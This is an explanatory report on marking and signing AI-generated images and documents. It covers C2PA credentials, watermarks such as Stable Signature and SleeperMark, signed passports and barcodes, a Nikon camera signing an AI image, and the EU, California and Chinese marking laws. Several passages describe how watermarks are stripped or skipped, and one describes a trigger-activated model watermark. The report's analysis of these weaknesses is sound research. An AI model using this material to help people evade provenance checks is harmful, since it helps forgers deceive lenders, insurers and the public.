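In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file had a Content Credential naming OpenAI. Reporters then uploaded it to eight social platforms, and all eight removed the credential, according to the newspaper's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see this.

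A platform can label a post without keeping the record, because it can read the record when a user uploads the file and then discard it. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested labelling on five platforms that had promised it. In its first audit, also in October 2025, the platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 AI posts. For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. IPTC then worked out why the results differed so much.

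| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Content from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's images |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Some images from Meta, its owner |

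Much of this resulted from ordinary incompatibility. Meta marked its images with an older, unsigned kind of metadata, which LinkedIn did not read. Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. These problems are fixable, and every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

Users also lose records by accident. The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept the Content Credential, but right-clicking the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a file without one. Platforms also have a reason to drop records, because they usually compress pictures, which changes the contents and breaks the link to the hash unless the platform signs a new record. The blogger Goedecke says each record also takes up tens or hundreds of kilobytes, which is expensive for a site with billions of images.

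Signed pictures remain rare, so a missing signature reveals almost nothing about a picture. By July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* had counted 15 signed images among the 6,845 that its software collected, or 0.22 percent.

### Recovering a lost record

An invisible watermark can survive some of the changes that destroy a signed record, but it holds too little data to replace one. Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, describe combining the two, using an open-source watermark called TrustMark. The watermark holds 100 bits, 28 of which are used to correct reading errors. The other 72 are enough for about 4.7 × 10²¹ ID numbers.

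Suppose the maker of the fake $48 receipt takes a screenshot of it. If the generator used this system, recovery would work as follows:

1. The clerk's software finds the watermark in the screenshot and reads the ID number.
2. It looks up the number in an online store and downloads the original signed record.
3. It calculates a fingerprint of how the screenshot looks and compares it with the one in the record.
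4. If they match, it shows the clerk that the receipt came from an AI generator.

Like the fingerprint check that Gowal and colleagues suggest for SynthID, the third step protects against copied watermarks. It uses a fingerprint rather than an ordinary hash because a screenshot has a completely different hash from the original, and a fingerprint is designed to tolerate such differences.

Software could also search by fingerprint alone, which works even if the watermark is gone. But it would have to send a query for every unmarked picture on a web page, because it could not tell which ones had ever been recorded. This would be slow and would reveal what people were looking at.

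Recovery fails if nobody maintains the store, or if the forger removes the watermark and changes the picture enough to alter its fingerprint. Collomosse and Parsons accept that determined people can remove the watermark, especially since anyone can download TrustMark, but argue that wide adoption is worth the risk.

### When a false picture gets a valid record

A forger usually wants to remove the record that a generator attaches to an image, but would like the image to carry a camera's record. In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a contributor to the site Nikon Rumors, got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that he converted the picture into Nikon's file format and used the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. The signed result was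 an exact digital copy of the AI image.

Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revoking a certificate works only if whoever accepts it checks whether it has been revoked. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) later tested one of Horshack's images in two approved checkers. Adobe's reported the signature as valid and the other reported it as invalid, but neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

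The C2PA standard makes it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, partly for privacy, because asking an authority about a certificate reveals that someone is looking at a file signed with it. The researchers think checkers should instead download lists of revoked certificates, which would avoid this privacy problem, but the standard forbids it. C2PA recommends that signers include in the record proof that their certificate was valid when they signed. That proof alone would not have exposed the pug image as a fake, since Nikon revoked the certificate only afterwards.

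Golaszewski and colleagues found other weaknesses. They replaced the trusted date on one image without the checkers detecting the change. They also changed the location on a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The phone had left the location outside the signed part of the file so that users could remove it for privacy. An insurer relying on either detail could accept an old photograph as evidence of last week's flood.

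Records can also fail verification when nobody has tampered with them. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, and the researchers blame expired certificates for such failures. A trusted timestamp can prevent this by proving that the file was signed before the certificate expired, but not every signer adds one.

The team concluded that people should not yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. One member, Neal Krawetz, is a prominent critic of the standard, but the examples are concrete and others can repeat them. Most of the examples involve faults in the rules and the software, and the signature mathematics was sound. Golaszewski and colleagues report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard include some of the changes they suggested. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed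 none of their remaining concerns.

Apple (2026) argues that C2PA records start too late, after the camera has processed the picture, and that a failure at any later step can go unnoticed. In the iPhone 18 Pro's optional Reference mode, the camera sensor therefore signs what it captures. This should block tricks like Horshack's, which put a finished file into the camera. Signing at the sensor does not by itself stop someone from photographing a fake receipt on a laptop screen, because the sensor did capture that scene.

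### Documents signed by their issuers

Cameras sign pictures regardless of their contents, but a passport office knows whether it issued a passport, so its signature can also confirm the passport's contents.

Modern passports contain a chip that stores the holder's details and photograph, along with the issuing country's digital signature. Passport readers at the border check the signature against that country's certificates. If a forger replaces the photograph on the chip, the signature is no longer valid. A copy of the unaltered data would still have a valid signature, so many chips also hold a private key that never leaves them. The reader sends the chip a random number to sign, and a copy without the key cannot produce the correct signature.

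Many phones can read these chips, so a bank can ask a new customer to hold a passport against their phone. The fake passports from OnlyFake would fail this check because they were only pictures.

Paper documents can use a signed barcode. French tax notices and some household bills have one called 2D-Doc, which contains the issuer's signature and the main facts, such as the person's name and address. The issuer signs these facts rather than the exact contents of an image file, so the barcode still works after printing, photocopying or a screenshot, all of which would break a Content Credential. The rest of the page has no protection, so the person checking has to use the facts from the barcode instead of the printed ones.

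A mobile driving licence lets the holder prove one fact without showing the others. The issuer hashes each item separately and signs the list of hashes:

$$h_i=H(r_i,\ \text{name of item},\ \text{value})$$

Here *H* is the hash function and *r* is a random number, different for each item. When the holder buys alcohol, their phone sends the shop the item "over 18: yes", its random number and the signed list. The shop's reader hashes the item with its random number and checks that the result is in the list. This doesn't reveal the holder's address. Without the random numbers, a shop could find the holder's date of birth by hashing all 40,000 or so dates in the past 110 years and seeing which one matched.

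The European Union plans to offer something similar through its digital identity wallet, a phone app that will hold identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records. Every member state is supposed to provide one by 24 December 2026, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Romania had launched its app by then (Liang, *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, 2026).

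In early December Gatis Ozols, a senior official in Latvia's digital ministry, said practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements. This may explain why Ozols's forecast was more pessimistic than the September count, since a country can release an app before anyone can certify it.

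### A perfect payslip that fails

The AI-edited payslips in the lending experiment by Ren and colleagues fooled nearly everyone because the fonts and layout were genuine. Suppose the payroll company had printed a signed barcode on each payslip, containing the employee's name, employer, month and pay. Suppose also that an employee who earned 2,400 a month wanted a loan that required 3,400, and the lender scanned every barcode with its own software.

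| What the employee tries | What the lender finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the printed pay to 3,400 | The barcode still gives 2,400 |
| Changes the pay in the barcode too | The signature fails |
| Signs the new barcode with a home-made key | The key does not belong to any payroll company on the trusted list |
| Copies the barcode from a better-paid colleague's payslip | The signature passes, but the name is wrong |
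| Replaces the barcode with a link to a fake checking website | The software finds no signature, though a clerk who followed the link might be fooled |
| Removes the barcode | There is nothing to check |

A better image generator would not help the forger in any of these cases. The last attempt is the most likely to succeed. It fails if the lender knows that this payroll company signs every payslip, but may well succeed if the lender also accepts unsigned ones. A more ambitious forger could get a genuine signature by bribing someone in the payroll office or registering a sham employer.

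### Marking originals instead of fakes

Someone holding a fake has a reason to remove any mark that identifies it as one. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a picture is genuine, since the forger may have removed it or used a generator that never added one. A signature on an original helps its honest holder, who has a reason to keep it. To add that signature to a fake, a forger would need the issuer's private key, whether they used ChatGPT, Photoshop or software they had altered themselves.

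But a missing signature is suspicious only when nearly all genuine documents have one. If *p* is the share of documents that are fake, *s* is the share of genuine ones that are signed, and no fake has a valid signature, then the share of unsigned documents that are fake is:

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-s)}$$

Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is fake.

| Genuine documents that are signed | Unsigned documents that are fake |
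|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 1 in 11 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 2 |

Even when 90 percent of genuine documents are signed, a clerk who rejected every unsigned one would turn away about 100 honest people for each forger. Signing is still useful, because the clerk can approve the signed documents quickly and spend more time on the others.

Signing is also more worthwhile for issuers that control every genuine copy. A country can put a chip in all its new passports, and once the old ones expire, a current passport without a working chip is suspicious whatever other countries do. Restaurant receipts come from a huge number of businesses, so a clerk cannot know which of them sign their receipts. A photograph of a broken vase has no issuer, so the nearest substitute for an issuer's signature is one from the camera.

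Some issuers have started using Content Credentials in this way. According to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, the British government is trying them on some of its own material so that people can recognise genuine announcements. A fake announcement would lack the signature, but this helps only people who know to look for it.

### What signing costs

The first difficulty is that older documents have no digital signature. The owner of a degree certificate from 1985 may need it for decades. The university could issue a signed replacement, provided it still exists and has kept its records. Signing methods also become less secure over time, so a certificate meant to last a lifetime needs a trusted date stamp and an issuer that renews its protection when they do.

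Small issuers would struggle to look after private keys. A café is more likely to sign receipts if its till software does so automatically, with the software company holding the key. This would make signing cheap, but the signature would show only that a receipt came from a particular brand of till, unless the company checked who its customers were.

The privacy risk of signing files depends on the system's design. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her editing software asked for her name and email address when she installed it, and it attaches Content Credentials that could identify her even though she never used AI. The C2PA standard lets people remove some sensitive details, but the World Privacy Forum warns that companies could build products that override these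 protections. Tracking dots raise a similar concern, although a name identifies a person more easily than a printer's serial number does.

Signed identity documents raise different privacy issues. If a shop has to ask the issuer whether a licence is valid, the issuer learns where the holder shops. Checking the signature on the spot avoids this. But a signature also makes a leaked document more harmful, because whoever finds it can prove to others that the details are real.

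People without a suitable phone could lose access to services if wallets became compulsory. Ozols says the EU wallet will be optional, which protects these people but also lets a forger claim to have no phone and send a picture of a paper document. A bank could ask customers who say they have no phone to visit a branch, where staff can feel the paper and tilt it to the light. But many online banks have no branches, and a visit is harder for people who live far away or cannot travel easily.

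The most serious risk is a stolen key, since anything the thief signs is indistinguishable from a genuine file or document. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false website certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting the company's certificates, including those of its honest customers, and it went bankrupt within weeks. A forger with access to the system that uses the key may not need to steal it. In October 2021 Covid certificates in the name of Adolf Hitler circulated online and passed the official European checks. Officials found no sign that anyone had stolen the signing keys, and suspected that people had misused their access to the issuing system.

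## Image generators that run on the forger's own computer

A forger who just wants to keep an AI mark off a fake doesn't need to steal a signing key, because some generators never add a mark. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, was one of the first capable image generators that anyone could download. Its developers also published a short program for making pictures with it, which put an invisible watermark in every picture, according to a copy of the original instructions at Ecosyste.ms. But the program added the watermark in a separate step after the model had finished. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The Stable Signature* that a user could skip this step by disabling a single line of code.

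Some users did not need to do even that. The instructions also mentioned Diffusers, a separate software library where more of the future development was expected to happen. Anyone who wrote a new program around the model had to decide whether to include a watermark.

The mark was also fragile. Testing their own version of the method, Fernandez and colleagues correctly read 86 percent of the hidden bits in an unedited picture. After cropping, the share fell to 52 percent, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

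### Building the mark into the model

Stable Signature, the method Fernandez and colleagues proposed, has no separate step to leave out. Generators like Stable Diffusion do most of their work on a compressed version of the picture, and a final stage then expands it to full size. Stable Signature retrains this final stage so that every picture it produces contains the same hidden number:

1. The researchers train a reader, a program that recovers a 48-bit number from a picture even after cropping or compression.
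2. They choose a number for the generator.
3. They retrain the final stage until the reader finds that number in whatever the generator produces.

The retraining minimises a total penalty with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{number}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{picture}}$$

The first part is high when the reader gets bits wrong, and the second is high when the picture looks different from what the original model would have made. Raising *λ* protects the picture but weakens the mark. The process takes about a minute on one graphics processor and uses fewer than 500 pictures.

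To check a picture, the reader extracts 48 bits and counts how many match the chosen number. An unmarked picture should match about 24 of them by chance. If the detector requires at least 41 matches, the chance of a false positive is

$$\sum_{k=41}^{48}\binom{48}{k}\frac{1}{2^{48}}\approx 3\times10^{-7}$$

or about 1 in 3 million. With a stricter threshold, chosen to give one false positive in a billion, Fernandez and colleagues detected 99 percent of unedited pictures. They still detected 84 percent after cutting away nine-tenths of the picture, and 65 percent after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. They calculated the false positive rate from the formula, since measuring such a low rate would take billions of pictures.

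As with SynthID, a mostly white payslip is a difficult case, because the retrained model embedded its signal in textured areas and left plain backgrounds almost unchanged.

### When people train the model further

People often train a downloaded generator on their own pictures, for example to teach it a cartoon style. This changes the model's parameters and can weaken a mark that exists only in those parameters.

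Fernandez and colleagues tried to erase their own mark by training the model further, and found that the pictures deteriorated before the mark did. A year later, *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reported that a different training method removed the mark and kept the picture quality, so the earlier test had shown only that one method of attack failed.

Changing a model can destroy its watermark even when the user doesn't intend to. In *SleeperMark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) put an earlier watermark, AquaLoRA, into Stable Diffusion, then trained the model on pictures in the style of the cartoon Naruto. The mark became unreadable after fewer than 100 training steps. Their own watermark, also called SleeperMark, was still almost perfectly readable after 1,600 steps.

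SleeperMark lasts longer partly because the model learns to add the mark only when a request begins with a secret trigger, so learning a new style interferes less. A company can use the trigger to test whether a website is running a copy of its model. This doesn't help a clerk with a fake $48 receipt, because the forger never typed the trigger and so the picture contains no mark. *RoMa* (Xie, Min and colleagues, 2025) also describes a mark meant to survive further training, and its purpose is also to prove who owns a model.

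The most relevant recent work for marking every picture comes from Meta, where Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a 64-bit mark into either the main generator or its final stage (*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*). Averaged over many kinds of edit, software reading the mark recovered 94.8 percent of the bits with the mark in the main generator and 96.8 percent with it in the final stage. Under the hardest combinations of edits, these figures fell to 83.4 and 91.3 percent. The generator was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of animals and everyday objects, so the results may not apply to receipts.

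Neither location is secure when the generator runs on someone else's computer. A mark in the main generator can fade with further training. A mark in the final stage survives that, but disappears if the user's software has a different final stage. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore recommend marking the main generator when an unmarked final stage is already public, but say that people can still remove the marks.

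| Where the mark is added | Why it can be missing from a downloaded copy's pictures |
|---|---|
| A separate step after generation | The user's software may leave the step out |
| The starting noise | The user's software chooses the noise |
| The main generator | Further training can weaken the mark |
| The final stage | The user may have a different final stage |

The marks that survive editing best are not necessarily the best for downloadable models. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking*, compared several systems on edited pictures, mostly at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Stable Signature's mark was detected in 82 percent of marked pictures, and the best marks in the starting noise were detected in almost all of them. But marks in the starting noise work only if the person running the generator chooses the right noise, and a forger with a downloaded copy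 has no reason to do so. Lee and Cho offered only untested conjectures about how well each kind of mark survives changes to the model.

Language models have the same problem. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that every watermark tested in Meta's Llama 2 became harder to detect as training continued. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), the best method detected 70 percent of marked text after 300 training steps but only 37 percent after 1,500, even with a false positive rate as high as 5 percent. These marks may help a developer find unaltered copies of its model, but a forger can probably weaken them by altering the model.

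### How good the downloadable generators are

Downloadable generators can now write readable text and edit existing pictures. According to heise online's *FLUX.2*, Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 renders text better than its predecessor and can edit images of up to 4 megapixels. That is enough for an A4 page at about 200 dots per inch, similar to an ordinary office scan. Editing may be more useful to a forger than generating a whole document, because a genuine receipt with a changed total keeps the shop's own layout.

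Black Forest Labs keeps its best version, FLUX.2 pro, on its own and its partners' computers. The downloadable version, FLUX.2 dev, has 32 billion parameters and was too large for home computers when it came out. NVIDIA said it needed 90 gigabytes of graphics memory, or 64 in a slower mode, and worked with Black Forest Labs on a smaller version for ordinary graphics cards. Newer models such as Qwen-Image-2.1 run on such cards.

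In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, people caught far more of the fakes made by Tencent's Hunyuan-Image-3.0, which anyone can download, than of those made by the best hosted generators. The test covered many kinds of photograph besides documents. It did not include Qwen-Image-2.1 or Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Image Klein, so the gap may have narrowed.

A company may mark pictures from its hosted service but let people who download its models choose whether to mark theirs. Black Forest Labs (2026) adds origin information to files from its hosted services, but its download pages only link to the C2PA standard for other developers to use. The code described in its *FLUX.2 dev* includes an example of an invisible watermark, which the company calls "an option" in its instructions. Stable Diffusion had much the same arrangement in 2022.

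### The survey of 50 image services

Many people use open-weight models through apps and websites that run the models for them. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular services. They made at least two pictures with each and checked the files for invisible watermarks, Content Credentials and other origin information.

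| Type of service | Services with any machine-readable mark |
|---|---|
| Companies running their own models | 8 of 10 |
| Apps and websites that name the outside model they use | 6 of 15 |
| Open models running on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | 2 of 10 |
| Apps and websites that do not name their model | 3 of 15 |
| Total | 19 of 50 |

Rijsbosch and colleagues are generous in describing this 38 percent as adequate watermarking. Five of the 19 services marked only some of their pictures. Another six relied entirely on unsigned text in the file, which a screenshot does not copy. Only three of the 50, including Google's Gemini, put an invisible watermark in every picture tested.

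The survey may have missed some watermarks, because the researchers could test only for those with public detectors. It is also out of date for some services, and predates OpenAI's adoption of SynthID. But it shows how easily a watermark can be missing from services built on a model, even when the model's maker provides a way to add one. Many services built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs had no detectable watermark, although both companies had published code for adding one. The researchers also tried five popular open models through the image-generation tool on each model's Hugging Face page, and found no watermarks.

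### How many forgeries a mark would identify

For a mark to identify a forgery, the generator has to add it, it has to survive until the picture arrives, and the recipient has to check. If *m* is the share of forgeries made with marked services, *s* is the share of their marks that survive and *c* is the share of recipients who check, then the share of forgeries identified is roughly

$$m\times s\times c$$

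Nobody has measured these shares, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that 70 percent of forgeries come from marked services, 60 percent of the marks survive and 30 percent of recipients check. Of 1,000 forgeries, 700 start with a mark, 420 still have it on arrival and recipients identify 126, or 12.6 percent. If half of the forgers using marked services switch to unmarked tools, recipients identify 63, or 6.3 percent.

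| Assumptions | Identified if nobody switches | Identified if half switch |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| 90% of marks survive | 18.9% | 9.5% |
| 60% of recipients check | 25.2% | 12.6% |
| 90% survive and 60% check | 37.8% | 18.9% |

If half the forgers switched to generators on their own computers, twice as many recipients would have to check images to compensate. More checking would also give forgers more reason to switch, so the two rates probably depend on each other. Few recipients check now, so a forger loses little by staying with a service that marks its images.

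The calculation treats all forgers alike, but those who remove marks are probably also the most likely to switch tools. If so, many of the people who leave a marked service would have removed the mark anyway, and identifications would fall by less than half. The formula also leaves out people who decide not to forge because they have heard about the marks.

### Whether casual forgers keep the defaults

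Supporters of watermarks can argue that few forgers will switch to generators on their own computers, since most are casual and use whatever is convenient. Counterfeiting gives this some support, since home forgers mostly used ordinary ink-jet printers. AI-generated receipts likewise became common only after a popular hosted service could produce readable text. Running a generator at home takes a suitable computer and some patience, which is a lot of trouble to forge a receipt for a $48 dinner. Ordinary people use marked services in large numbers, since companies using SynthID mark more than half a billion files a day.

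But someone who never thinks about marks can still end up with a tool that adds none. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 30 of the services they studied through the top results for "AI image generation" in Google and Apple's App Store, excluding companies that ran their own models. Only 9 of the 30 added any mark. ChatGPT marks its pictures, but a casual forger who chooses an app from the search results instead may well get an unmarked one.

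Forgers can also buy fakes from someone more determined, as OnlyFake's customers did. If a website like that ran a model that didn't watermark its images, thousands of casual buyers would get unmarked fakes without knowing what a watermark was. A colour copier without banknote detection could not serve so many people at once.

Casual forgers may also account for only a small part of the losses. Suppose nine out of ten forgeries are $100 expense claims and the tenth is a $5,000 loan fraud. Marks that identified every expense claim but missed the loan fraud would catch 90 percent of the forgeries but only about 15 percent of the losses.

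Expense-software companies could collect better evidence fairly easily, because they already have AI receipts that they detected in other ways. If they ran a sample through the public watermark checkers, the share with a mark would roughly estimate *m* × *s*, which is 42 percent in the example. Repeating the test every few months would show whether forgers were moving away from marked services. The sample would exclude fakes the companies never caught, and Google's ban on bulk checks would limit its size unless Google made an exception.

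### Other places to put the control

Rijsbosch and colleagues want the companies that train image models to build in sturdier marks. Most of the services that named an outside model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, so changes at a few companies could reach a large number of apps. Images would then be marked unless an app developer removed the mark. Current law puts most of the burden on app developers, many of which are much smaller than the companies that supply their models.

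This would help only with new models. Two of the five popular models tested on Hugging Face in 2025 were early versions of Stable Diffusion. Unlike old banknotes, which eventually wear out, an old model can stay in use as long as someone keeps a copy.

The researchers also suggest Hugging Face as a place to enforce marking. The site could easily do this for image generators that run on its own computers, by marking each picture before showing it to the user. Enforcing marking on downloaded models is harder. Hugging Face could make sample pictures with each new model and reject the model if they had no mark, but many harmless models would fail. The Naruto experiment shows that a hobbyist can destroy a mark just by teaching a generator to draw cartoons. Developers of open models could reasonably object that such a rule would penalise this kind of retraining, which is the main reason people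 download their models.

A hosting site could also record who downloads a model. Before downloading FLUX.2 dev, users have to log in, share their contact details and accept a licence, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*. The site could in principle also give each user a copy with its own hidden number, as Fernandez and colleagues proposed for Stable Signature. In a simulation with 100,000 numbers, they traced 98 percent of unedited pictures to the right copy. The share fell to 40 percent after combined edits, but they never accused the wrong user.

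Individually marked copies would work much like tracking dots and raise the same privacy objections. The mark would identify only the person who first downloaded the copy, who might have passed it on. People already share modified models. For example, another account on Hugging Face offers a repackaged version of *FLUX.2 dev*. Black Forest Labs relies on its licence, which requires users to run filters against unlawful content, and it may check known users at random. These measures could influence a business with a public website, but Black Forest Labs is unlikely to learn about someone forging receipts on a laptop.

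App stores could require image apps to mark their output. Of the 16 phone apps on the survey's list, five added a mark, and three of those marked only some pictures. A store could test an app by making a few pictures with it before approving it, and again after updates. The rule would not affect websites or desktop software, but it would cover many of the tools that casual forgers are likely to find. Small developers would need a free and reliable way to add marks, ideally one that came with the model.

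Phone makers already control the generators they build into their products, and Apple plans to use SynthID. Extending the requirement to every program that can produce an image would bring back the problems that Murdoch and Laurie raised about putting banknote detection in open-source software and general programming tools.

Social platforms and shops can control which pictures they accept, whichever generator the forger used. They could refuse pictures with no record of their origin, but for now this would mostly turn away honest people. A more practical option for insurers is to ask customers to photograph damage through the insurer's own app instead of uploading a file. A customer then couldn't simply submit a generated picture, but could still point the phone at a fake on another screen.

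## Voluntary agreements for banknotes and legal duties for AI marks

Central banks got banknote detection into copiers, scanners and image software mainly by asking manufacturers for help. The marking of AI-generated images also began voluntarily. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House they would develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI content. Since then the European Union, California and China have made marking compulsory.

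### From a recommendation to a signed agreement

In 1993 the National Research Council committee advised the Treasury to study whether requiring new colour copiers and printers to put serial numbers in their output would be worth the cost, and to seek legislation if so. For banknote detection, it said only that the Treasury should "strongly encourage" manufacturers to include it. The committee thought a cheap chip could add a serial number in any colour machine. Detection needed electronics that many ink-jet printers lacked, and it was unclear how easily a skilled hacker could defeat it.

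Manufacturers started cooperating without a law requiring it. The Bank of Japan suggested involving the Japanese copier makers, and by July 1995 their trade association had a tracing system in use. Armand told Greenspan that the association had developed this system voluntarily and that Omron had done the same with the banknote detector.

But the central banks were also considering compulsion. The manufacturers were resisting the second detector, so the banks decided to send a delegation to Japan. They also thought a law might eventually be necessary to keep out imported copiers and scanners without adequate protection, and asked a small group of experts to study the legal issues. Import bans would have seriously threatened companies that sold colour copiers worldwide. *Tracking dots in printers* argues that manufacturers volunteered because they feared regulation, which is plausible, but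 the article infers this motive.

In June 1998 Armand's study group reported that it had signed a memorandum of understanding on banknote detection with the copier makers' association. The memorandum covered every production line of colour laser copiers started after 1 January 1997, and all the major manufacturers were installing the detectors. Such a memorandum usually records the parties' intentions and is hard to enforce in court, but there were so few manufacturers that the central banks could easily see whether each one complied.

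The American government wanted tracing in printers too. In a 1998 solicitation, which the Associated Press later obtained, it specified that any colour printer "must include a tracing system" that identified the machine in all its output. This was meant to let investigators trace a forgery even if banknote detection failed or somebody bypassed it. A solicitation sets terms only for companies that want government work, so the requirement did not bind the whole industry.

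The G10 governors authorised the CDS in May 2000. At about that time, *Making money* in Fraud Intelligence quoted a spokeswoman for the Bank for International Settlements as saying that anyone who tried to copy a note would be "referred to a website", but the bank would not explain how the system worked. In March 2004, the bank announced that several leading hardware and software companies had adopted the system voluntarily because counterfeit money could harm their customers.

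Newsday's *Adobe Helped Gov't Fight Counterfeiting* (2004) called Adobe's cooperation one of the rare times that American technology companies had put outside code into commercial products at officials' request. The article also named Ulead Systems, a Taiwanese company, among the software makers that blocked banknotes. Microsoft said it had not built the technology into Windows, where it could have reached far more people than through Photoshop.

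### Europe's plan for compulsory detection

European officials did consider a legal requirement. In January 2004, Newsday reported a formal European Union proposal to make all software companies include similar technology. According to *Don't bother trying to scan and print your banknotes*, the law firm Pinsent Masons' summary of a report in The Observer, the EU expected to publish legislation before the end of the year, and it would also cover products such as scanners and printers.

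The European Central Bank (ECB) publicly supported the idea. According to The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*, it wanted the rules to apply to importers as well as manufacturers. Euro counterfeiting was not rising at the time. Authorities removed about 307,000 fake euro notes from circulation in the first half of 2004, slightly fewer than the 311,000 removed a year earlier.

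Murdoch and Laurie pointed out that open-source software was an obstacle to such a rule. Declan McCullagh, who ran the Politech mailing list, also questioned whether GIMP's programmers would care what a government demanded.

The proposal apparently never became law. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group still says on its website that companies adopted the system voluntarily. In November 2025 the *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2025) described banknote detection as a system that central banks support and use, and did not mention any duty on manufacturers. Neither source explains what happened to the proposal. Officials may have decided a law was unnecessary because companies were already cooperating. Richard Wall, who represented the Bank of Canada in the central banks' group, said in 2004 that the group was "very happy with the response".

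### What the released documents show

EFF says it asked ten US agencies for records about tracking dots and that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing released some in December 2008. These records show that governments and manufacturers cooperated closely and that the manufacturers carefully controlled this cooperation.

In 1997 the copier makers told Armand's study group that they wanted to charge for the software that identified a copier from its dots. Each country would pay 500,000 yen for the first upgrade and 200,000 yen for later ones. Draft rules limited the software to central banks and national police headquarters. The association would check each request through the study group's secretary or the country's embassy in Japan, and send one master set per country. A named official had to control any further copies and promise that nobody else would ask about the details.

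The central banks also made an arrangement with ink-jet manufacturers. In January 2004, Foster wrote in draft wording for a public statement that the suppliers had agreed not to release details of their anti-counterfeiting measures. She was almost certainly referring to banknote detection, since ink-jet printers are not known to print tracking dots. Her wording is therefore poor evidence of an agreement about the dots.

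None of these papers is a signed agreement to put tracking dots in every colour laser printer. In 2015 EFF wrote that some of the documents suggested a secret agreement among all the major manufacturers, but that it did not know whether this was correct. In 2017 it described the dots as "a result of secret agreements between governments" and the printer industry. The documents support the claim of secret cooperation on tracing, but the only signed agreement they describe is the one on banknote detection.

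According to Dave_Minsky, in *FOIA Request Shows Which Printer Companies Cooperated With US Government*, the Secret Service responded to a later request in 2012 by naming the companies that had helped it identify counterfeiters: Canon, Brother, Casio, HP, Konica, Minolta, Mita, Ricoh, Sharp and Xerox. This is a news-site user's summary of the agency's reply, and "helped" could mean answering police enquiries as well as printing dots.

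### What the AI laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, which offer an AI system under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that a provider must mark its system's output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. Providers can choose the method, such as a watermark or a signed record, but the method must be effective, robust and compatible with other systems as far as is technically feasible.

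A deployer that publishes a deepfake must tell people that it is one. The legal definition is wider than the everyday one and includes a convincing false picture of an existing object, place or event. Ordinary users have no duties under Article 50, so an employee who fakes a restaurant bill may commit fraud but does not break the marking rules.

The rules started to apply on 2 August 2026, but companies with generators already on the market got extra time to add machine-readable marks. The European Commission proposed a deadline of February 2027 in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on an earlier deadline of 2 December 2026.

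The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies a recognised way to comply with Article 50. The first draft, from December 2025, asked companies to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because no single method was good enough. It also asked them to provide a free way to check for the marks. Google has said it is signing the code. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 50.

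California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators of images, video or audio with more than a million monthly users. The provider must put a hidden mark in each file containing the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique number. It must also give users the option of a visible label and offer a free tool that detects its marks.

In October 2025 the state delayed the law's start and extended it to other companies. From January 2027 large online platforms must show users whether a file has an origin record that follows a widely used standard. From 2028 makers of new cameras and phones must let buyers add such a record to genuine photographs. The law therefore covers marks on genuine photographs as well as on AI images, whereas Article 50 covers only AI content.

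China's labelling measures place duties on more parties. AI services must add a hidden label to a file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. They must also add a visible label where the content might mislead the public. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check uploads for labels and other signs of AI, and tell readers whether a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and app stores must check how an app labels its output before accepting the app.

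| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the main duties | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from older generators | 2 August 2026, delayed from 1 January | 1 September 2025 |
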